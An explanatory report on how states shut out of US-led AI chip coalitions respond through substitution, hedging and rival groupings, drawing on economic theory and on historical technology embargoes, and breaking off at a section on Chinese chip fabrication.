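# How states shut out of AI coalitions respond: substitution, hedging and rival groupings

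## Exclusive AI clubs and the choices open to outsiders

An exclusive AI club is a group of states that share the means of building advanced artificial intelligence and can withhold them from others. The most important clubs so far have formed around the United States. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of AI chips to China, and it then brought in allies whose companies make chipmaking machines. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. An outsider is a state to which a club denies some benefit, wholly or in part. China is the clearest case, but many other states are only partly excluded, and they too have had to decide how to respond.

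### What a club can withhold

Developers train a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The goods worth withholding from outsiders are therefore the chips, the tools for making them, rented computing power, and the finished models.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips on which developers train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Newcomers struggle to enter because a leading-edge factory costs something like $20 billion and the share of working chips on each silicon wafer rises only with practice. A new entrant therefore pays the full price of a factory and then sells worse chips for years.

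Even fewer companies make the chipmaking tools. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Each machine produces light of a very short wavelength by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. ASML and its suppliers needed roughly two decades to make this work reliably. American and Japanese firms dominate most of the other steps, such as depositing and etching thin layers of material. A step like this is called a chokepoint because the few suppliers that control it can cut others off.

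Data centres full of such chips supply computing power, which customers anywhere can rent over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers, since few other companies can raise the money, secure the electricity and get priority for chips all at once. Only a handful of developers, most of them American, train the most capable models, and they usually keep the models on their own servers and sell access. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and no government can recall them afterwards.

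These goods differ in how much control the supplier keeps after delivery. A chip keeps working whatever the seller's government later decides, while a lithography machine needs the maker's engineers and spare parts. Suppliers can cut off rented computing power and access to hosted models within hours. A state that rents everything can start quickly and cheaply, but is also the most exposed to a cutoff.

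### The allied chip controls

The first club relies on export licences, which are government permissions to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the need for a licence depends on the item, destination, buyer and intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge, reviews applications under policies that range from presumed approval to presumed denial. So a licence requirement is not in itself a ban, and the government can tighten or loosen it without changing the list of controlled items. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved some chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

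BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of 2022, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. BIS had set its threshold at 4,800. The A100's successor, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800. In 2022 a chip also had to exchange data with other chips above a certain speed before the control applied, but BIS dropped that test a year later. BIS multiplies by bit length because a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and a manufacturer could otherwise change a chip's rating by choosing a different kind of operation to count.

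The US export controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips and the tools for making them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim since then has been to keep companies headquartered in China from obtaining the computing power that frontier models need. American law also reaches chips made in Taiwan, because under the "foreign direct product" rule a foreign-made item needs a US licence if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment.

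The American controls left a gap in chipmaking equipment, because the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron could have taken over much of the business that their American competitors had to refuse. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding, which they never published. Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands began to require them for some of ASML's older machines, having withheld the extreme ultraviolet ones from China since 2019. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rule named China.

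This club has no charter, secretariat or list of members. Each government applies its own law, so an outsider who wants a particular machine needs to persuade only the government whose company makes it.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to turn restrictions aimed mainly at China into a global system. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the rule's new controls on both advanced chips and model weights, which are a model's trained parameters.

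Eighteen partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and the other states under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, were in a middle tier. BIS capped ordinary imports for each of these countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the cap, and companies that met strict security conditions could exceed it.

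The White House also used access to reward alignment, offering to double the ceiling for governments that brought their export controls and technology security into line with its own. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, said the scheme was meant to give the most advanced American models, and the large clusters of chips needed to train them, to destinations willing to accept safety and security conditions.

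The scheme was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Morrison Foerster reported that industry and partner governments had protested. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the United States still has the legal means to build another tiered system.

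### Pax Silica

The Trump administration formed a different kind of club, Pax Silica, a diplomatic partnership led by the State Department. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition of trusted partners meant to compete with China over the supply chains behind AI. Seven states signed its founding Declaration in Washington in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Netherlands, home to ASML, took part in the launch, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, sent guests, but neither signed.

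Ng (2025) reported in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* that the Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding. Its signatories "encourage" joint projects in areas ranging from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models, and they recognise the importance of coordinating enforcement of their own rules on sensitive technology. The closest the Declaration comes to a membership benefit is a statement that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, according to the full text reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. It does not specify how many chips a trusted partner gets or what happens if a member is refused.

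The declaration also exists in a milder version. The December original refers to "coercive dependencies" and to keeping technology from "countries or entities of concern". The version on the Lithuanian government's website, *Pax Silica Declaration*, calls the dependencies "excessive" and omits the countries of concern. It also omits a phrase about "state-backed" overcapacity, an old complaint against China. Neither version names China, but a government with a large Chinese trade to protect would find the second much easier to sign, and that was probably the purpose of the changes.

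Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026, and India signed in New Delhi on 20 February, according to Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). The European Commission signed on behalf of the European Union on 25 June, in a week when the State Department announced ten new member countries. By August the Declaration had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF.

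A second, wider group formed at the same June summit, where 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Its text appears in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories support light, "pro-innovation" regulation. They plan to conduct joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, expand access to computing power, and explore exporting their AI technology jointly. These are also statements of intention. Signing did not make a country a member of Pax Silica, though some press reports have treated all 35 as members. Bahrain's ambassador signed the Statement when the alliance had not yet formally admitted the kingdom, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) noted.

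An inner circle followed on 15 November 2026, when the United States, the other six founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration at a "Founders Retreat". Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account. The ten governments agreed that they want to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, and sensitive technology, meaning goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capability whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial and logistics hubs, and security.

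This is more specific than the founding text, but it is still political cooperation. The signatories took on no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) pointed out. The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The same outlet described a proposed cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would speed qualifying shipments through customs. If the department builds it, companies without trusted status would be at a concrete disadvantage.

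### Degrees of exclusion

BIS decides who may buy AI chips based mainly on destination, buyer and use, rather than on membership of Pax Silica. A state outside the group can often buy chips without a licence, while a member may need one.

Singapore shows how far apart the two systems are. It helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced a new chip rule in a press release of the same date, and under that rule exports of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries generally need a licence. Lithuania is the reverse case. In September 2026 its foreign minister was still only planning to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026), yet Lithuania was not among the destinations for which BIS required chip licences. (The EU's signature in June had arguably brought it half inside already.)

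Which states count as outsiders also changes. Five of the ten states that signed in San Francisco (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule less than two years earlier. A government planning a data centre that will run for a decade has to consider both its current status and how long that status is likely to last.

For a long time, states shut out of buying chips could still rent computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that renting it out was not an export, and did not restrict the practice until its rule of November 2026, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It therefore makes sense to ask which good an outsider lacks, and whether the obstacle is a refusal, a licence queue or absence from the meetings where others make plans.

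### What an outsider can do

An outsider has six broad choices.

- Substitute: make the withheld good at home, or buy it from another supplier.
- Divert or rent: bring in controlled chips through a third country or a false buyer, or use chips abroad over a network.
- Retaliate: restrict exports of something the club needs.
- Hedge: keep working ties with rival suppliers or blocs, so as not to depend on either.
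- Found a rival grouping, or counter-coalition, such as the China-initiated World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization of July 2026.
- Accept the club's terms.

Few states choose only one of these options. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration shortly after adopting a package meant to strengthen Europe's own chip supply, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Accepting terms can involve much more than signing a declaration. In February 2026 G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, proposed to give continuous, verifiable information on where its American chips are and who is using them, Middle East AI News reported. Most buyers of computer hardware would find that intrusive, but G42 evidently thought the chips were worth it.

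How much a state will concede depends on what it could do otherwise. Its outside option is the best it can manage without the club. The club's leverage is the largest concession the outsider would make to gain or keep access. If V is the value of access to the outsider and O the value of its outside option, then leverage is

L = V − O.

In an invented example, access to the club's chips is worth $100 billion to a country over ten years, while home-made chips and rented computing power are worth $60 billion. The country would then give up at most $40 billion worth of policy changes, money or independence to get in. If its own chips improve until the alternative is worth $80 billion, the most the club can ask for falls to $20 billion, even though the club's chips haven't changed.

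The formula applies only if the club is willing to sell. An outsider that expects a refusal whatever it does has no reason to concede anything, however badly it wants the chips. Exclusion may still slow such a state down as a competitor, but it does not work as a bargaining tool.

Exclusion can weaken or strengthen a state's outside option, O. Closing a smuggling route lowers O at once, but a ban that leaves domestic chipmakers with a captive market may raise it some years later. The value of access, V, also rises with each advance in the club's technology. There are two competing hypotheses about the net effect. One is that exclusion increases the club's leverage because its technology improves faster than outsiders can find replacements. The other is that exclusion speeds up the rise of rivals because it gives outsiders the motive and the guaranteed customers to build alternatives they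 would otherwise have built later or not at all.

Chinese state media have an obvious interest in promoting the second view. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, dismisses the ten signatories as an "exclusive small circle". The growth of Chinese chipmaking since 2022 does not settle the matter on its own, because Beijing was subsidising the industry long before the export controls. The second view needs evidence that rivals rose faster than they would have if the chips had stayed on sale.

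## What theory and earlier technology clubs suggested, 1945 to 2021

Economists and political scientists debated what exclusion achieves long before anyone restricted AI chips. Some gave good reasons to expect outsiders to give in, and others to expect them to resist, set up rival organisations or deal with both sides. These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each applies only under particular conditions.

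### Why outsiders might give in

The idea that one country's dependence gives another power over it owes most to Albert O. Hirschman, a German-born economist who published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. His main example was Nazi Germany, which spent the 1930s buying up the exports of its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe, often at generous prices. By 1938 Germany took almost 60% of Bulgaria's exports. The trade was vital to Bulgaria but minor for Germany, so an implied threat to stop it gave Berlin considerable leverage. Hirschman called this the "influence effect". The economist Barry Eichengreen recounted in a 2026 column on the book's revival that hardly anyone noticed it when it came out.

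Hirschman measured a state's dependence by what it would lose if the trade stopped, after it had done its best to find other buyers and suppliers. This is roughly V − O in the leverage formula. He also stressed how long and painful the adjustment would be, so his prediction holds where switching is slow. A country that could find new suppliers within a season would not be very dependent, however large the trade.

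*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the argument from pairs of countries to whole networks. Networks tend to centralise, because newcomers join the service that most others already use. SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions, grew from roughly 500 users in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 in more than 200 by 2016. Banks built it to save money, but a government with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

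To use a network hub against other countries, a government needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that let it direct the hub. In finance, the United States and its European allies together had both. On the internet, Washington could spy by compelling American companies to hand over data, but it had no legal means of making them cut off other countries. Where several countries host the hubs, their governments have to act together, as the American, Dutch and Japanese governments did over chipmaking tools in 2023. The method also fails for goods with many sellers. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has no single point of control.

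Outsiders sometimes join a club they would rather did not exist. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, attributed this to "go-it-alone power". Some members may be worse off than they were before the club was founded, but they stay because the others would carry on without them. Gruber (2009), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, argued that a powerful group can remove the old status quo from the set of feasible options. In the leverage formula, the club's existence lowers O even if the outsider does nothing.

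Gruber's best-known case is the North American Free Trade Agreement. According to Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, the Canadian and Mexican governments intensely disliked the agreement but joined, without being bullied, so as not to be left behind. The argument holds only if the core members do well without the outsider and their cooperation leaves the outsider worse off than before. It is also disputed as a general account of world politics. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join when balance-of-power thinking predicts resistance, but disagreed with his explanation of why such resistance had declined.

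The trade economist Richard Baldwin described a related process in 1993, in his "domino theory". When a trade bloc forms or deepens, exporters in non-member countries lose business to competitors inside it, and they lobby their own governments to join. Each new member enlarges the bloc's market, so exporters still outside lose more business, which pushes the next country to join. For example, Austria, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and Norway applied to join the European Community between 1989 and 1992, as it completed its single market. In *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?* (2010), Baldwin and Jaimovich built an index of how strongly one agreement should push third countries to sign their own, and found contagion under a range of statistical specifications.

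Baldwin's domino theory assumes that excluded states can join the club. Exporters lobby for membership because they can expect to get it, and exporters in a state that the club will never admit have no such reason to lobby. The theory therefore fits Pax Silica's rapid growth in 2026 much better than it fits China.

### Why outsiders might resist or hedge

Large losses do not reliably produce large concessions. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) opens with two examples. United Nations sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq did not give up any Kuwaiti territory in response. A year later, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building. This did far less damage and involved no threat of force, but the Israeli government lost an election partly over the issue, and its successor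 agreed to a freeze.

Drezner's explanation is that a target considers future disputes as well as the immediate loss. A concession gives the other side something it can use in the next dispute and shows it that pressure works. These effects matter much more to a state that expects many further disputes than to one that expects few. As a result, governments are most eager to coerce their adversaries but gain the least from coercing them.

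Where a rupture would hurt the target far more than the sender, Drezner expects significant concessions from an ally and moderate ones from an adversary. Where the difference in harm is small, he expects minor concessions from an adversary and no attempt to coerce an ally. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, tested his model statistically and reported strong support. If he is right, access to the same chips should win much larger concessions from Abu Dhabi than from Beijing.

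Even Farrell and Newman expected chokepoints to become less effective with use, as states that refused to concede looked for other ways to get what they lacked. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing seems to have rethought its whole reliance on foreign chips. In their account, states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Farrell and Newman thought the greatest danger to American power was the defection of European allies, who have hubs of their own or could build them.

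Some outsiders respond by setting up their own organisation. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes cases in which a group of dissatisfied states uses one international body to challenge another. Sometimes these states move the issue to an existing forum. In the 1980s, when developing countries were blocking stricter patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, rich countries took intellectual property to the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization and got what they wanted. At other times dissatisfied states create a new body, as with the International Renewable Energy Agency.

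Morse and Keohane set out a sequence of conditions under which a group of states creates a rival to an existing body. The group must have failed to change the body from within, or have no way to do so. It must also have an outside option, which usually requires members with money and influence. Without them, its challenge may remain symbolic. The threat of a rival should normally then be enough to make the existing body adapt. A rival appears when the body does not believe the threat, or when a member with a veto blocks the change.

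An institution's members may refuse to make concessions because they doubt that dissatisfied states will act on their complaints. The UN Security Council made only minor changes to its terrorist sanctions list during years of complaints about the lack of due process. It gave people a real route off the list only after the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that put the sanctions into effect. By the same reasoning, founding a rival body can be a sign that bargaining has failed, but it can also restart the bargaining, since paying for an organisation is better proof of resolve than complaining. Morse and Keohane offer this as a framework for describing cases, not as a theory of when rivals succeed.

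Most states are neither adversaries of the club nor firmly inside it. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, says these states usually hedge, and compares governments with farmers and fund managers who face high stakes and an uncertain future. In an earlier article on how south-east Asian states dealt with China's rise, Kuik said they deliberately combined policies that work against each other. Some, such as closer trade, maximise the gains if relations go well, while others, such as defence ties with a different power, limit the damage if they don't. Hedging makes sense only while the future is uncertain and neither side can force a choice. A club could therefore end hedging if it could supply its goods only to buyers that dropped the other supplier, and could check that they had done so.

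### An illustration in numbers

This illustration uses invented figures and ignores interest. Access to a club's goods is worth 30 a year to an outsider. The outsider can instead pay 100 once to build a substitute. The substitute is worth 10 in its first year, and its annual value rises with practice to 25 in the fifth year and stays there.

| Year | Substitute yields | Total yield so far, minus the cost of 100 | Most the club can extract if access stays worth 30 | Most the club can extract if access gains 5 a year |
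|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −90 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 13.75 | −76.25 | 16.25 | 21.25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | −58.75 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 21.25 | −37.5 | 8.75 | 23.75 |
| 5 | 25 | −12.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 25 | +12.5 | 5 | 30 |

A state that the club refuses to supply will build its own substitute and recover the cost of 100 in year six. Once it has spent the 100, it compares the 30 from club access only with what its substitute now yields. The most the club could charge for readmission therefore drops from 20 in year one to 5 in year five, so a club that excludes first and tries to bargain five years later has lost most of its bargaining power.

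It could have charged much more by selling access from the start. The substitute costs 100 and yields 212.5 over ten years, a net gain of 112.5. Access over the same period is worth 300, so the state would pay up to 187.5 for a secure ten-year contract, or nearly 19 a year.

The only changed assumption in the last column is that the value of access rises by 5 each year because the club's technology keeps improving. The substitute gains only 3.75 a year while it matures, so the club's leverage rises even though the outsider is building as fast as before.

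Now suppose the club sells access for 5 a year. The state keeps 25 a year, the most the substitute ever yields, and saves the 100 cost of building it. It has no reason to build unless it fears being cut off.

Suppose a state that fears a cut-off is planning for ten years, and the club may stop supplying it after the fifth. If the state relies on the club, it ends up with 250 if supply continues and 125 if it stops, since five years is too short to recoup the investment in a substitute started then. If it starts building a substitute at the outset and buys access while the substitute matures, it ends up with 150 either way. Building at the outset is better if the state thinks a cut-off is more than 80% likely. If a sudden cut-off would also cause 75 in damage, because banks and hospitals had come to depend on the club's goods, the threshold falls to 50%.

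Drezner's mechanism gives the state another reason to build a substitute. If the state believed that each yearly payment of 5 would cost it another 14 in later disputes, it would do better to build and stop paying, even if it saw no risk of a cut-off. A club can therefore lose leverage just by looking unreliable, because each threat it makes, even one it never carries out, makes a substitute more valuable to everyone who depends on the club.

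### CoCom and the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

Earlier technology clubs are the nearest thing to a test of these ideas, though in each case it is hard to know what the outsider would have built if it had not been excluded. The longest-lived was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which the United States and its west European allies set up in November 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It was based in Paris and had no treaty. Members drew up lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and any member could veto an exception. CoCom had 17 members, including Japan, when they dissolved it on 31 March 1994.

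The Soviet bloc responded mostly by copying. In December 1969 the Soviet Union and five allies agreed to build a common family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, which IBM had first delivered in 1965. Production of the first copies began in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. Soviet factories also copied Intel's microprocessors several years late. They were making a version of the 8080, introduced in 1974, by about the end of the 1970s, and a version of the 1978 8086 by about the mid-1980s. Espionage helped the bloc obtain Western technology. American intelligence reported in 1985 that Western hardware and documents were benefiting more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year.

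Countries that copied foreign technology had to wait for the original to exist, and mass-producing the copy proved harder than designing it. East Germany spent billions of marks on microelectronics and in 1988 presented its own one-megabit memory chip, two or three years after Japanese companies had begun mass production. At about that time, a 256-kilobit chip, the previous generation, cost East Germany 534 marks to make, while the world price was 4 or 5 West German marks. By then most Western estimates put the Soviet bloc around a decade behind in computing overall.

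The Soviet Union would certainly have built computers without the CoCom embargo. Engineers in Kyiv had a computer running by 1951, and Moscow had been pursuing industrial self-sufficiency since the 1930s. The BESM-6, in production from 1968, was an original Soviet design that performed about a million operations a second. The embargo also does not explain the whole Soviet lag, since Soviet washing machines were bad too, and nobody restricted sales of those to the Soviet Union. CoCom probably did more to raise the price and lower the quality of what the bloc built than to determine whether it built anything.

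Steel pipe is a clearer case of exclusion causing substitution. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was buying large-diameter pipe from West Germany for an oil pipeline to eastern Europe. In November 1962 NATO, at American urging, recommended that its members stop selling it, and Bonn made its companies break contracts for some 163,000 tonnes. Within months a works in Chelyabinsk was making pipe of the required size, and the pipeline opened perhaps a year late. The embargo sped up the Soviet industry but did not make it good enough to replace imports. Moscow evidently would have kept buying if it could, because it went back to German suppliers after NATO dropped the embargo in 1966, and in 1970 it ordered 1.2 million tonnes in exchange for gas.

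CoCom was hardly a bargaining tool, since it named no concession that would end the restrictions on the Soviet Union. The closest thing to a test of leverage was a separate American law. In 1974 Congress made normal tariffs and trade credits conditional on freer emigration, chiefly for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the terms in January 1975. Jewish emigration had already been falling from about 35,000 in 1973, and it dropped to about 13,000 in 1975. Drezner would predict roughly this outcome with an adversary that expected many more disputes.

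Keeping the club together took constant effort. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline. The British, French, Italian and West German governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave way in November. The factories using the American technology were European, so the dispute illustrates the weakness that Farrell and Newman identify when more than one government controls the hubs.

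### The nuclear suppliers and India, 1974 to 2008

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. In response, seven exporting countries from both sides of the Cold War, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on what they would sell and to whom. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. That year the United States began requiring buyers of its nuclear exports to accept "full-scope safeguards", meaning international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The group as a whole adopted that requirement in 1992.

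Canada stopped helping India almost at once, leaving a power reactor in Rajasthan half built. Indian engineers finished it, and it entered service in 1981. They then adapted the Canadian design and built a series of reactors with Indian industry, starting near Madras in 1984. Progress was slow, and by 2000 India had about 2,700 megawatts of nuclear capacity, far below the government's target of 10,000. India tested weapons again in May 1998, so denying it technology had not achieved its main purpose.

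India would have built reactors even without the export controls. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded its nuclear programme, had set out a plan for self-reliance in 1954, twenty years before India's first nuclear test. It would start with Indian uranium and eventually use thorium, which India has in abundance. But India had also been buying foreign reactors and would presumably have bought more, so the controls changed the mix of foreign and Indian reactors and slowed the overall expansion.

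Argentina is a better example of exclusion prompting a programme. Its government began building a secret uranium enrichment plant in 1978, after the United States had tightened its terms for supplying reactor fuel, and announced its success in November 1983. The timing and officials' explanations suggest that the supply problem prompted the programme, though Argentina might have wanted enrichment eventually anyway. A decade later it accepted full safeguards, and in 1994 it joined the suppliers' group.

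South Korea, another case in Drezner's book, gave in to American pressure. In 1975 it was planning to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Washington threatened to withhold finance for South Korean power reactors and hinted that the alliance was at stake. Seoul cancelled the purchase in January 1976. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and did not expect decades of conflict with it, whereas India saw the whole system of controls as a permanent attempt to keep it in second place.

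The suppliers exempted India from their rule on 6 September 2008, after three years of American lobbying. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, to inspection and to continue a voluntary moratorium on tests. It did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it kept the other eight reactors closed to inspectors. India conceded much less than the inspection of everything that Washington had demanded in 1978.

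This partly matches the fall from 20 to 5 in the illustration, since India had built a substitute and access was worth less to it. But the Bush administration also wanted India as a counterweight to China, and would probably have asked for fewer concessions for that reason alone. India also still needed uranium from the club, which its engineers could not replace as they could a Canadian reactor. The country mines little uranium, and by 2008 a fuel shortage had its reactors running at only about half their capacity. India would probably have conceded even less if it had had plenty of uranium.

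### China's exclusion from Western space projects

China's exclusion from Western space programmes came in stages. In the 1990s its rockets launched American-made satellites commercially. Congress then concluded that American companies had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches, and from 1999 the United States treated commercial satellites as munitions. Chinese launches of American satellites soon stopped. China was also not among the fifteen countries that signed the International Space Station agreement in 1998. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special certification.

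In October 2003 the European Union let China join Galileo, its planned satellite navigation system, and China promised €200 million. But the Europeans denied China access to the encrypted government signal, and after the EU took over the funding in 2007 they excluded Chinese companies from the main contracts.

China already had its own system, BeiDou, which it had approved in 1994. The first two satellites, launched in late 2000, covered China and its surroundings. China began a much larger second generation in 2004, less than a year after signing up to Galileo and well before the Europeans pushed it out. This looks like the hedging Kuik describes, since China paid into a partnership while preparing for it to fail. BeiDou offered a regional service from December 2012 and a worldwide one from July 2020, 25 years after the American GPS became fully operational.

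China would surely have built some version of BeiDou anyway, because no large military power would want to rely indefinitely on navigation signals that a rival could switch off. But with full rights in Galileo, including the encrypted signal, it might have settled for a regional system for many years instead of going global so soon. Excluding China also caused problems for Europe. A satellite that China launched in April 2007 transmitted on frequencies that Galileo's planners wanted for their encrypted service, and the two sides argued about the overlap for years.

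Exclusion did even less to start China's space station. Beijing approved a crewed space programme in September 1992, with a station as its third and final stage, six years before the agreement on the International Space Station and nineteen years before the Wolf Amendment. China could also turn to Russia, which agreed in 1995 to sell it Soyuz spacecraft technology and train two astronauts. The first Chinese crewed flight followed in October 2003. American restrictions left this route open, so China's alternatives were always better than Western policy alone would suggest.

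Tianhe, the core module of China's space station, went into orbit on 29 April 2021. The finished station has three modules and about a sixth of the mass of the International Space Station. If the international station's partners had admitted China around 2000, Beijing might have postponed its own station or built a smaller one, and several partners would have had some say in how China spent its money. The United States instead offered China no terms for joining and gained no concessions.

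China also found partners. In 2018 it invited all UN members to propose experiments for its space station, and the following year it selected nine projects with participants from 17 countries. In March 2021 it agreed with Russia to build a lunar research station and opened the plan to other countries, five months after the United States and seven partners had signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon. This fits the pattern that Morse and Keohane describe, with the US Congress as the player whose veto blocks any accommodation. Russia's participation is more revealing than China's because Russia was a founding partner in the International Space Station and could have stayed with the Western programme.

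## From October 2022: China builds its own AI chips

When the United States restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022, the Chinese government had been financing a domestic chip industry for eight years. It set up a national semiconductor fund in September 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then some $22 billion. Made in China 2025, its industrial plan of May 2015, set a target to make 70% of core components and basic materials at home by 2025. A second chip fund followed in 2019 and a third, of $47.5 billion, in May 2024. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is one of the main beneficiaries of the third fund, according to Enki AI's *SMIC’s AI Chip Strategy 2026*.

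By 2022 the money had bought less than the planners hoped. China spent more than $400 billion on imported chips in 2021, more than it spent on crude oil. A Wuhan company that aimed to rival TSMC had also collapsed with its factory unfinished.

Exclusion also began before 2022. In May 2019 Washington put Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, on a trade blacklist, and in September 2020 it stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It added SMIC to the blacklist that December. Chinese chipmakers had therefore already faced two or three years of restrictions by 2022, and a comparison that starts that year misses any effects those restrictions had already had.

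### Design

Chinese companies could design good AI chips in 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910, launched in 2019, had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,100, four-fifths of that of Nvidia's A100. In August 2022 the Shanghai start-up Biren announced a chip whose claimed specifications beat the A100's. But both companies had relied on TSMC to make their chips, and TSMC suspended its work for Biren soon after the October controls.

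Huawei's main AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950. The research group Epoch AI puts its speed at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit operations.

Huawei's 950 counts for 0.5 of an H100 in Epoch AI's totals, down from about 0.8 for its 2025 predecessor, the 910C. The 910C had two dies, or pieces of silicon, of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, and it cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres. But the 950 handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers natively, which makes many models faster to run.

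Some industry analysts consider the 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). They may mean memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. One version of the 950 reads 4 terabytes a second and the H200 reads 4.8, but the H200 is twice as fast in raw arithmetic.

Chinese chip designers are limited mainly by what SMIC can manufacture and what memory they can get. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

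### Fabrication without extreme ultraviolet light

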